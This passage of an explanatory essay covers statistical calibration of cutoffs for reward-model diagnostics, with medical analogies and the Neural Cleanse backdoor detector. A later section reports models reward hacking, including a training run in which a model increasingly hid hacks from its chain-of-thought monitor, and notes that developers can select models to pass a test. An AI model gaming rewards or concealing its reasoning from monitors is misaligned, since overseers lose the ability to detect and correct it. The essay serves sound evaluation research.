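| Flawed models flagged | 450 of 500 | 62 of 69 |
| Sound models flagged | 50 of 500 | 93 of 931 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 90% | 40% |

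In the second population, most alarms are false because sound models far outnumber exploitable ones. The test classifies only 90% of these models correctly, whereas a tool that never raised an alarm would classify 93.1% correctly.

The 6.9% base rate is only an illustration, taken from the share of tests (9 of 130) in which Gui and colleagues found that a smaller budget helped. The share was 8 of 26 on the MBPP+ programming problems and 1 of 104 on the other four tasks. At those base rates, 80% of the diagnostic's alarms would be correct on programming and 8% elsewhere, so the overall figure of 40% is too low for programming and too high for the other tasks.

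A calibration study with equal numbers of planted-flaw models and clean controls would give a PPV of 90%. That figure applies only where half the models are flawed. Sensitivity and the false-alarm rate can carry over to ordinary models if they are similar enough to the models in the study, but the developer has to recalculate the PPV using the base rate of flaws among ordinary models.

### Why 405 sound models?

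If 6.9% of models are flawed and the developer wants 90% of alarms to be right, the test can raise only one false alarm for every nine correct ones. Among 1,000 models, it raises about 62 correct alarms, so it can raise at most 6.9 false ones among the 931 sound models, a false-alarm rate of 0.74%. Higher sensitivity alone would not meet the target, because if the test caught every flawed model but kept its 10% false-alarm rate, only 43% of its alarms would be right.

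Showing that a rate is this low takes many models, even if none of them raises a false alarm. If the true rate is r, the chance of no false alarms among n sound models is (1 − r)^n. The highest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of this result satisfies

$$(1-r)^n = 0.05, \qquad r \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For r to be no more than 0.74%, n has to be about 405.

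Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, used the rule to caution surgeons. They collected reports on keyhole removal of the appendix or gallbladder in which no patient had died or lost a limb from an injury to a major blood vessel. The upper limit on the risk ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on how many patients a report covered.

For the diagnostic, a perfect record on a small number of sound models leaves the PPV very uncertain:

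| Sound models, no false alarms | Upper limit for false-alarm rate | Lowest PPV at a 6.9% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 32% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 69% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 82% |
| 405 | 0.74% | 90% |

The third column assumes that sensitivity is 90%, which also needs evidence. If the test flags 18 of 20 flawed models, the 95% interval for its sensitivity is 68% to 99%. If sensitivity were 68%, the developer would need about 536 sound models instead of 405.

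A good test can also fail this check by chance. A test with a true false-alarm rate of 0.2%, well below the limit, has only a 44% chance of producing no false alarms on 405 sound models. If one false alarm occurs, the required number of sound models rises to about 640.

Few developers could find this many reward models. The RewardBench 2 study covered 113, and even if all were sound and none raised a false alarm, the PPV could still be as low as 72%. It is easier to restrict the test to uses where losses are common. At the 31% base rate on programming, a false-alarm rate of 4.4% is low enough for 90% of alarms to be correct. Showing that the rate is that low takes about 68 sound models.

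### When there are no false alarms yet

*The First Positive* (Smith, Winkler and Fryback, 2000) addresses this problem. One of the three had a newborn daughter who tested positive for a genetic disorder that affects about 1 in 250,000 newborns. The test was new, and none of the 13,000 babies screened before her had tested positive. By the rule of three, the false-alarm rate could be anywhere from 0 to 3 in 13,000, so the chance that she had the disorder was anywhere from 1.7% to 100%.

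To get a more useful answer, they started with a prior distribution, a description of which false-alarm rates seemed plausible before the screening, with an average of 1 in 1,000. Updating it with the 13,000 negative results lowered the average to 1 in 14,000, which put the baby's chance of having the disorder at 5.3%. Two other priors gave averages of 1 in 2,300 and 1 in 30,000, or chances of about 0.9% and 11%. Follow-up tests showed that she was healthy.

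The choice of prior matters a lot when data are scarce. For a diagnostic with no false alarms on 20 sound models, two standard priors meant to be neutral give PPVs of 59% and 74%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such priors can lead to conflicting conclusions and recommends using what is already known about the test.

It also warns that using the 95% upper limit in later decisions to be conservative can backfire. A team that treated the 14% limit in the table as the actual rate would conclude that only 32% of alarms are right. The team might then ignore an alarm that is probably much more reliable than that and use a flawed reward model.

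### Count reward models, not prompts

The rule of three requires independent observations. For a claim about the next reward model, each reward model counts as one observation, so running 20 models on 500 prompts each produces 10,000 measurements but only 20 observations. Extra prompts make each model's T more precise, but they don't show how much T varies from one sound model to another.

The same applies to tasks and to subsets of prompts. The 130 tests by Gui and colleagues came from only 13 reward models (five tasks each, in two halves). Imagine a tool that raises no false alarms in 130 tests of this kind, all on sound models:

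| What counts as an observation | Number | Upper limit for false-alarm rate | Lowest PPV at a 6.9% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every test | 130 | 2.3% | 75% |
| Every reward model | 13 | 21% | 24% |

If T depends only on a model's weights, its value is the same on all five tasks, and the second row is the right one. If T varies with the task, the five verdicts contain some extra information. For k models with m verdicts each, and a correlation of ρ between verdicts on the same model, the effective number of observations is

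$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{km}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

With a correlation of 0.5 between results from the same model, 13 models tested on five tasks provide about as much information as 22 independent observations. Counting two halves of the same task separately would add very little, because they share the reward model, the policies and the kind of problem.

The 13 models may provide fewer than 13 independent observations. Judging by their names, they belong to about eight families, including three sizes of InternLM2 and two models each from Athene, Skywork and Starling. Models in a family may share training data and so make the same errors. A team that calculates an interval by resampling should therefore resample whole models, or whole families if there are enough of them.

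Clean controls raise the same problem. A team could train 405 of them from one base model by changing only the random seed, but even if the cutoff flagged none of them, that result would apply only to that base model and training recipe.

The number of flawed models can be an even tighter limit. According to *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)*, the effective sample size for a yes-or-no outcome is the size of the smaller group. It cites advice to have at least 10 to 25 events for each candidate variable when selecting the most relevant ones. The 130 tests include nine losses, which is too few for even one variable.

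### What each mistake costs

Suppose the developer knows p, the probability that a model with a given value of T is flawed. Acting on an alarm is a mistake if the model is sound, so its expected cost is (1 − p)C_FA, where C_FA is the cost of a false alarm. Not acting is a mistake if the model is flawed, so its expected cost is pC_miss, where C_miss is the cost of a miss. Acting is cheaper when

$$p > \frac{C_{FA}}{C_{FA}+C_{miss}}$$

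C_miss is the extra cost of missing a flaw compared with catching it. In *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019) give an example with ovarian tumours, where a missed cancer has a cost of 95, a detected one 15 and unnecessary surgery 5. The extra cost of a miss is 80, so surgery is worthwhile when the probability of cancer exceeds 5/(5 + 80), or about 6%.

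The formula can also be applied to an existing cutoff. *Quantifying the added value of new biomarkers* points out that prescribing statins once cardiovascular risk reaches 7.5% assumes that missing a case is about 12 times as bad as treating someone unnecessarily.

The first of two example decisions for reward models is whether to drop a chatbot from N = 32 to N = 4 after an alarm, as in the earlier example. A false alarm lowers accuracy by 3 points and a miss lowers it by 6, so N = 4 is better when p exceeds 3/9, or 33%. The earlier example came out exactly even because two of the six flagged models were flawed, which puts p at one third.

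The second developer plans to release a reward model for others to build into their products. After an alarm, the developer can delay the release and measure V(N) directly, at a cost of 1 unit. Releasing a flawed model costs 51 units because nobody can recall every copy. Catching the flaw still costs 1 unit for testing, so C_miss is the difference, 50 units, and testing is worthwhile when p exceeds 1/51, or about 2%.

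To turn these probabilities into cutoffs on T, suppose that T is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and that its mean is 0 in sound models and 2.56 in flawed ones. A cutoff of 1.28 then gives the 90% sensitivity and specificity of the running example. The table shows the total cost of mistakes per 1,000 models at a base rate of 6.9%:

| Cutoff on T | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Cost for chatbot (points) | Cost for release (units) |
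|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.77 | 96% | 22% | 630 | 330 |
| 1.28 | 90% | 10% | 320 | 440 |
| 2.03 | 70% | 2.1% | 180 | 1,040 |

The best cutoff is 2.03 for the chatbot and 0.77 for the release. The cutoff that balances the error rates isn't the best for either. Using the chatbot's cutoff for the release would roughly triple the loss from errors, mostly because of missed flaws.

The cutoff also depends on the action available. If the second developer could only scrap the reward model, and the loss was 40 units for scrapping a sound model and 51 for missing a flaw, p would have to exceed 40/91, or about 44%, to justify scrapping it. An alarm that is right 40% of the time is therefore a good reason to test a model but not to scrap it.

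Wynants and colleagues conclude that statisticians cannot find the best threshold from the data alone, and that researchers should report results at several. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* describes a hospital programme that shows clinical teams the number of alerts, the PPV and the sensitivity at several thresholds before they choose one. Developers of reward-model diagnostics could similarly publish a table of results at several cutoffs instead of setting a default.

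### The best-looking cutoff

Many researchers instead try every possible cutoff and keep the one that separates the groups best. *Dangers of Using "Optimal" Cutpoints in the Evaluation of Prognostic Factors* (Altman, Lausen and colleagues, 1994) criticized this practice in cancer research. *Suboptimal analysis using 'optimal' cutpoints* (Altman, 1998) reports that the practice makes a marker unrelated to survival appear statistically significant about 40% of the time, instead of the intended 5%, and that a reported p-value of 0.002 is really about 0.05.

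These false positives are false claims that the marker works, not false alarms about individual patients. Searching for the best cutoff also makes error rates look lower than they are. Suppose the developer measures a useless T in 10 flawed and 10 sound reward models. If the developer can choose both the cutoff and which side of it counts as flawed, the best choice will classify 67% of the 20 models correctly on average. On new models with the same mix, that choice would be right 50% of the time. With 100 models in each group, the apparent accuracy would still be about 56%.

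Holländer, Sauerbrei and Schumacher, in *Estimating the Effect of a Prognostic or Risk Factor*, demonstrated the problem with data from 109 breast cancer patients. The marker was the share of tumour cells that were copying their DNA. The best cutoff, 10.7%, gave a p-value of 0.007, and patients above it appeared to have 2.37 times the risk of relapse, another cancer or death. The researchers then shuffled the marker values among the patients 100 times, which removed any real relationship. The best cutoff was still significant in 44 of the shuffles.

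Their correction for the search uses z, the size of the test statistic that corresponds to the smallest p-value, and ε, the share of values at each end of the range that the search leaves out:

$$p_{\text{cor}} = \varphi(z)\left(z-\frac{1}{z}\right)\ln\frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2}{\varepsilon^2} + \frac{4\varphi(z)}{z}$$

Here φ is the standard normal density. With ε = 0.1, the p-value of 0.007 becomes 0.123, so the evidence for the marker largely disappears. After correction, only 5 of the 100 shuffles were significant.

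The estimated effect needs its own correction. Holländer and colleagues shrank the relative risk to 2.10 and repeated the whole cutoff search on resampled patients to get a corrected interval. It ran from 0.74 to 5.97, compared with 1.27 to 4.43 before correction.

Another warning sign is an effect or cutoff that changes from one dataset to the next. The recent study *TMEM164 mRNA in Adult Glioblastoma* applied the search to three groups of brain tumour patients. High TMEM164 activity seemed harmful in two groups and protective in the third, and the best cutoff fell at a different point of the distribution in each group. In one group, a p-value of 0.0041 rose to 0.094 after correction.

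The simplest remedy, which Altman (1991) recommended in *Categorising continuous variables*, is to specify the cutoff without looking at the outcomes. If a team already has a trustworthy estimate of p for each value of T, it can calculate the cutoff from the costs. Otherwise, it can search for a cutoff on one set of reward models and measure the error rates on another. Cross-validation, which repeats this split many times within one dataset, uses scarce models more efficiently. In *A simulation study of cross validation*, the best-looking cutoff overstated the relative risk by about 10%, while cross-validation understated it by at most 5%. Each split should keep reward models from the same family on the same side.

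### What conformal methods guarantee

Conformal methods set a cutoff with a guaranteed error rate without assuming that T follows any particular distribution. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) explain the general theory in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*. To limit the false-alarm rate to α, a developer computes T for n sound reward models, sorts the values from lowest to highest and uses the value at position ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉ as the cutoff, where the brackets mean rounding up.

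With 99 sound models and α = 10%, the cutoff is the 90th lowest value. If the next sound model is of the same kind as those 99, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. Ten of those places are above the cutoff, so the model has a 10% chance of landing above it.

For a false-alarm rate of 0.74%, this method needs only 134 sound models, with the cutoff at their highest value. That is a third of the earlier 405 because the guarantee is weaker. It holds on average over the sets of 134 models the developer might have drawn. For the set actually drawn, the true false-alarm rate has a 37% chance of being above 0.74%. Setting the cutoff at the highest value among 405 models reduces this chance to 5%, which is the rule of three.

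*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) shows that small calibration sets are more likely to produce a cutoff that flags far too many sound models. With a target false-positive rate of 10%, the true rate exceeds 20% in about 8% of cases when the calibration set has 19 sound models, and in well under 1% when it has 99. *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022) cites a proof that the chance of greatly exceeding the target approaches zero as the calibration set grows.

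The guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the old and new models is equally probable. This is slightly weaker than requiring independent draws from one population, but reward models can easily violate it. The next model may have a new base model, or the calibration set may consist of clean controls while the next model is an ordinary one. Releasing whichever version has the lowest T also violates it.

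A guaranteed false-alarm rate also doesn't make T informative. If T were a random number, the cutoff would still flag 0.74% of sound models, but it would flag the same share of flawed ones, so the PPV would equal the base rate of 6.9%.

### Yes or no, a probability, or "undetermined"

A yes/no verdict suits an automated pipeline, where software has to choose a budget without waiting for a person. Wynants and colleagues make a similar case for risk groups in emergency medicine, where doctors have little time to deliberate. Fixed verdicts are also easy to audit, since anyone can count how often they were wrong.

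Its weakness is that it treats very different models alike. In the running example, a reward model with T just above 1.28 has a 7% chance of being flawed and one with T = 4 has a 99% chance, but both get the same alarm.

Reporting the probability keeps this difference and lets the chatbot developer and the releasing developer apply their own cutoffs. But the probability has to be calibrated, so that about 30% of the models with a reported probability of 30% turn out to be flawed. Checking this to within 10 percentage points takes about 80 models with that reported probability. The probability also depends on the base rate, so a developer who moves from programming to science questions has to recalculate it. Most teams could test only a few dozen reward models, so a figure such as "37%" would look far more precise than it is.

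A three-way verdict adds "undetermined" to yes and no. Gui and colleagues used a similar scheme for measured curves, classing 24 of their 54 main simulations as declining, 20 as still rising at the largest budget and 10 as inconclusive or levelling off. Five of the inconclusive curves had apparent peaks, even though their errors followed a Laplace distribution, for which theory rules out a decline. A yes/no rule based on apparent peaks would have misclassified all five.

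Conformal methods can produce the same three categories for T. The developer sets one cutoff from sound models and another from flawed ones, and calls a model undetermined if its value is not unusual for either group. In the running example, limiting each error rate to 5% leaves 13% of models undetermined, and limiting each to 1% leaves 40% undetermined. The 1% limit needs at least 99 models of each kind, while 19 of each are enough for the 5% limit.

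Costs provide another way to set the boundaries. The developer can release the model, test it directly or scrap it. If testing costs 1 unit and gives the right answer, it is the cheapest option whenever the probability that the model is exploitable is between 2% and 97.5%, so nearly every doubtful model should count as undetermined. If doctors have to label the responses and testing costs 20 units, the range shrinks to between 39% and 50%. Above about 22 units, testing is never the cheapest option, so the developer needs only a yes/no verdict.

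The third category, "undetermined", is probably the best choice while calibration sets are small and direct measurement is easy, but it can be abused. A tool that called every model undetermined would never make an error, so its author should publish how often it gives that answer. The author should also report models whose T lies between the cutoffs separately from models too unlike the calibration set for either cutoff to apply. More calibration models of the same kind might settle some of the first group but wouldn't help with the second.

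## What goes wrong when an uncalibrated cutoff is shipped?

Most people who write diagnostic tools don't have hundreds of reward models to calibrate them on, so they tend to pick a plausible cutoff and release the tool. That is a reasonable first step, but users may then treat the resulting labels as findings.

### From a default to a finding

The reward-lens library's bias detector returns a record for each bias, with the effect size, the number of response pairs and a field called "verdict". The default probes supply far fewer pairs than the 30 that Nadaf advises, but the reward-lens paper's own summary of findings leaves this out. It states that Skywork penalises confidence and formatting, that ArmoRM rewards them, and that both strongly penalise sycophancy.

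Nadaf then combines the sycophancy result with the finding that Skywork's score rises along the direction the library calls "agreement", and concludes that Skywork rewards substantive agreement but penalises flattery. Half of that conclusion depends on two pairs of responses. Elsewhere, Nadaf names the agreement direction as a candidate for removal from the reward head. If Skywork does reward substantive agreement, removing that direction would make the model worse.

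Details of a software setup can also get lost. The rlwatch documentation page *reward hacking* describes a tool that monitors reinforcement learning runs. The tool issues a warning when variance reaches three times its baseline and a critical alert at six times. It also warns when a statistical test suggests that the values have split into separate clusters. If the user hasn't installed an optional package, the tool substitutes a simplified test that the documentation calls unreliable for borderline cases. Two developers with the same data and settings could therefore get different warnings without knowing why.

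A false alarm makes a developer delay or discard a sound reward model, while false reassurance lets a flawed one through. The scores can also rank a worse model above a better one. For example, the order of reward-lens's cascade scores for Skywork and ArmoRM may reflect only their units. Raising a cutoff reduces false alarms but increases false reassurance, and it can't correct a misleading ranking because it doesn't change the order of the scores.

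### The Epic sepsis score

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, the medical records company Epic Systems released a model that scores hospital patients for their risk of sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters. But the model was proprietary, so outsiders could not easily examine it.

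*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) independently tested the model on about 38,000 adult hospitalizations at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 7% of them. The researchers counted a score of 6 or higher as an alert. At that cutoff, sensitivity was 33% and the positive predictive value was 12%, according to the newsletter Patient Safety Solutions.

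Out of every 1,000 hospitalizations, about 180 produced an alert. About 22 of those patients had sepsis, and about 45 others had sepsis without an alert. The score therefore caught about a third of the cases, which is only somewhat better than the 18% that flagging the same number of patients at random would have caught.

The model's ROC AUC was 0.63. In Epic's own tests at three sites, it ranged from 0.76 to 0.83, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but defined sepsis by billing codes alone. Billing codes record what a hospital charged for, so they are an imprecise guide to who had sepsis and when it began.

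Wong and colleagues say another likely cause is that the model used antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors order antibiotics once they suspect an infection, so a high score could simply reflect the doctor's judgement. A reward-model diagnostic could have a similar fault if its author calibrated it against another reward model's scores instead of against checked answers.

The Michigan result held beyond one hospital. The meta-analysis combined three studies with a total cohort of 922,754 and found an AUC of 0.65 (95% interval 0.61 to 0.70). Results varied between sites far more than chance would explain, and the studies used different cutoffs (5, 6 and 8).

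Epic released a second version in 2022. As *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains, the first version had fixed coefficients, while the second trains on local data and uses a standard clinical definition of sepsis. Wong and colleagues tested both versions on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. The new version did better at every site, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. To compare the sites, the researchers found the score at each one that would catch 60% of cases:

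| Health system | Score that catches 60% of cases | Share of alerts that are right | Cases left out of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 20% | 20% |

Even after local training, a score of 20 would be an alert at Michigan and unremarkable at Emory. No single default could serve both.

The last column matters because Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. Counting those patients as missed lowers sensitivity at Michigan from 60% to 42%.

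The share of correct alerts also depends on what counts as correct. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and when the researchers evaluated each high score separately, only 2% to 4% were followed by sepsis within four hours.

These studies measured the accuracy of alerts, so we can't use them to estimate how many patients the first version harmed. They do show that a weak tool can stay in use for years. More than 100 organizations were still using the first version in August 2025, almost three years after the second came out.

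### Neural Cleanse and the number 2

There is an AI precedent in research on backdoored image classifiers, which choose an attacker's preferred class when an image contains a trigger, such as a small sticker. Neural Cleanse, a detection method published in 2019, searches for the smallest change that would push images from the other classes into a given class. If one class needs a much smaller change than the rest, it may be the target of a backdoor.

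*Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) describes how the method turns this into a number. If L_i is the size of the change for class i and m is the median of these sizes, the anomaly index is

$$A = \frac{|\min_i L_i - m|}{1.4826 \times \mathrm{median}_i\,|L_i - m|}$$

The method classifies a model as backdoored if A is above 2. *PolicyCleanse* (2022) notes that the constant 1.4826 assumes a Gaussian distribution. For Gaussian data, multiplying the median deviation by 1.4826 gives the standard deviation, and about 95% of values lie within 2 standard deviations of the mean.

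*Towards A Critical Evaluation* concludes from this that a model with an index above 2 is more than 95% likely to have a backdoor. *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021) also describes an index above 2 as 95% confidence in a backdoor, and treats a model with any lower index as clean.

Neither reading follows from the formula. Five percent is the share of ordinary Gaussian values that lie so far out, whereas the chance that a flagged model is clean also depends on the base rate. The method also picks out the smallest value among all the classes. A single class falls more than 2 standard deviations below the mean about 2.3% of the time, but the smallest of many does so far more often:

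| Number of classes | Chance that a clean model exceeds 2 |
|---|---|
| 10 | 21% |
| 43 | 63% |
| 100 | 90% |

These figures are for sizes that are independent and Gaussian, with a known mean and standard deviation. Real sizes can't be negative and may be far from Gaussian, so the true rates could be much lower or higher, and the only way to measure them is to test clean models.

Later tests of Neural Cleanse found several problems. *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* (2021) reports that the cutoff of 2 sometimes gave very high false-positive rates. It describes the choice of threshold as somewhat arbitrary and reports the AUC instead. *Quantization Backdoors* found that the method usually detected ordinary backdoors but was sometimes unstable when the trigger's size, shape or pattern changed. In *Pick your Poison* (2023), the trigger that Neural Cleanse reconstructed for the class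 "airplane" looked like an actual airplane. A clean classifier ought to respond to that too, so a small change that produces the target label doesn't necessarily indicate tampering.

*Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports two backdoored models that passed a detection cutoff, one of them with a less suspicious score than a clean model. On a ten-class dataset, the clean model had an index of 1.32, and the backdoored models had 0.81 and 1.65. All three passed. Lowering the cutoff to 1.5 would catch one backdoored model and still pass the clean one, but any cutoff low enough to catch the other would also flag the clean model. The comparison involves only three models, and it tests a new attack designed to evade such defences, so ordinary backdoors may be easier to detect.

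*PolicyCleanse* also applied the formula to game-playing agents, with a cutoff of 4. Under the Gaussian assumption, a single ordinary value exceeds 2 on one side about once in 44 times and exceeds 4 about once in 32,000, so the false-alarm rates for the two cutoffs differ by a factor of about 700. The Gaussian assumption still needs checking for both cutoffs.

### Passing the test without fixing the flaw

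Even when a cutoff is well calibrated, developers may select reward models to pass the test. Suppose a cutoff catches 90% of flawed reward models, and a developer's training recipe always produces the flaw. If T varies randomly from one training run to the next, each model has a 10% chance of passing. A developer who trains up to 20 models and stops at the first pass has an 88% chance of getting a model that passes, and that model will have the same flaw as the others.

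Training directly against a diagnostic can do more damage. Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and may openly mention a plan to game the grading. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 OpenAI paper, found that a monitor that could read the reasoning caught reward hacking in coding tasks much better than one that saw only actions and outputs. The number of such mentions is therefore a useful diagnostic statistic, as long as the model has no incentive to hide them.

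Google accidentally created that incentive in a training run where a penalty for taking shortcuts also affected the model's written reasoning, as described in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that open discussion of shortcuts, measured by hacking-related terms, fell by 61% over the run. But solution features that Google associates with hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

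If hacking itself rose by the same 26%, every 100 hacks at the start would have become 126 by the end, and the number of silent ones would have risen from about 11 to 46. A developer who watched only the hacking-related terms would have seen a large improvement while the problem was getting worse. A cutoff on those terms would also have become less sensitive, because the share of hacks visible in the reasoning fell from 89% to 64%.

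This was one small run, not part of any production model, and the solution features measure hacking only indirectly. But in a similar Google run where the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning, the frequency of hacking-related terms stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the fall.

In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, the blogger thezvi concludes from earlier evidence of this kind that developers should train only on the final output, and never on the signal they use to detect misbehaviour. For reward models, this rule would forbid adding T to the training objective. Nadaf proposes running diagnostics during training and raising an alarm above a threshold, which doesn't break the rule by itself. But a team that adjusts its recipe every time the alarm sounds, and keeps the changes that stop it, is still selecting for low T.

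Reinforcement learning can also make an earlier reassuring result obsolete. The AI company Prime Intellect found that a hack's initial frequency helped predict whether it would emerge, but training amplified even hacks that started with a frequency near zero. It concluded that no initial frequency was low enough to be safe.

### The case for shipping a default anyway

If a tool's author removes the cutoff, many users will invent their own, probably after looking at their results. Searching for the best-looking cutoff makes even a useless statistic seem to work. A default the author fixes in advance avoids this bias and lets teams compare results. The author also usually knows the statistic better than its users do.

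A rough default cutoff can be good enough for triage. Suppose a team has 30 reward models, three of them flawed, and time to measure V(N) for ten. If the tool flags ten models, including two of the flawed ones, the team finds two flawed models, compared with one on average if it picks ten at random. The eight false alarms add no work, because the team would have tested ten models anyway.

This argument is strong if a direct test follows every flag and nobody treats the other 20 models as cleared, since one of them is flawed. Its strength also depends on how much work the follow-up takes. At Michigan, staff using the first version of Epic's sepsis model would have had to assess about eight flagged patients for each one with sepsis.

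But triage among 30 models doesn't need a cutoff, because the team can sort them by T and test the top ten. The argument therefore supports shipping the statistic more than shipping the verdict. A default cutoff is more useful when models arrive one at a time, with nothing to sort. In that case, the same cutoff could trigger a label that names the next step, such as "measure V(N)", instead of "exploitable", which is a claim the author hasn't tested.

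### Safer ways to report a value

One alternative is to show the value against a reference distribution. For Neural Cleanse, the tool could report that a model's index is higher than those of 17 out of 20 clean classifiers with the same number of classes. This replaces the Gaussian assumption with data, and users can see that the reference group is small. However, an unusual model isn't necessarily flawed, since some model in any group must have the highest value. The reference group also has to match the model, and the Epic scores show how much even similar hospitals can differ.

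Another option is to withhold the verdict below a minimum sample. This would be easy in reward-lens, because the number of pairs is already in the same record as the verdict. A minimum of 30 pairs would have removed every verdict based on the default probes. It would be an improvement as long as the tool still shows the measured difference and its interval to anyone who wants a rough indication. However, 30 is arguably an arbitrary cutoff too, and users could reach it with near-copies of the same pair. Even a large number of pairs wouldn't validate the verdict's cutoff, because validation requires many reward models.

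The tool can display its context of use, its version and when it expires. The version should cover optional components so that rlwatch users know which test ran. The expiry could be a date or an event, such as a new base model that the calibration set doesn't include. If the verdict suddenly disappears, users may copy the old cutoff into their own code. Letting the verdict lapse but keeping the number visible would reduce the temptation.

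For the earlier invented probe with two response pairs, a report that combined these ideas might read:

> On the confidence probe, the biased version scored 1.1 points higher on average across 2 pairs (95% interval −0.17 to 2.37). This is too few pairs for a verdict, which requires at least 30. There are no reference values for this base model, and the probe has not been tested as a predictor of best-of-N loss. This is version 1.0.0, due for review in June 2027.

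This entry is longer than a one-word verdict and less convenient for an automated pipeline. But anyone who copies the whole entry into another report also copies the sample size.
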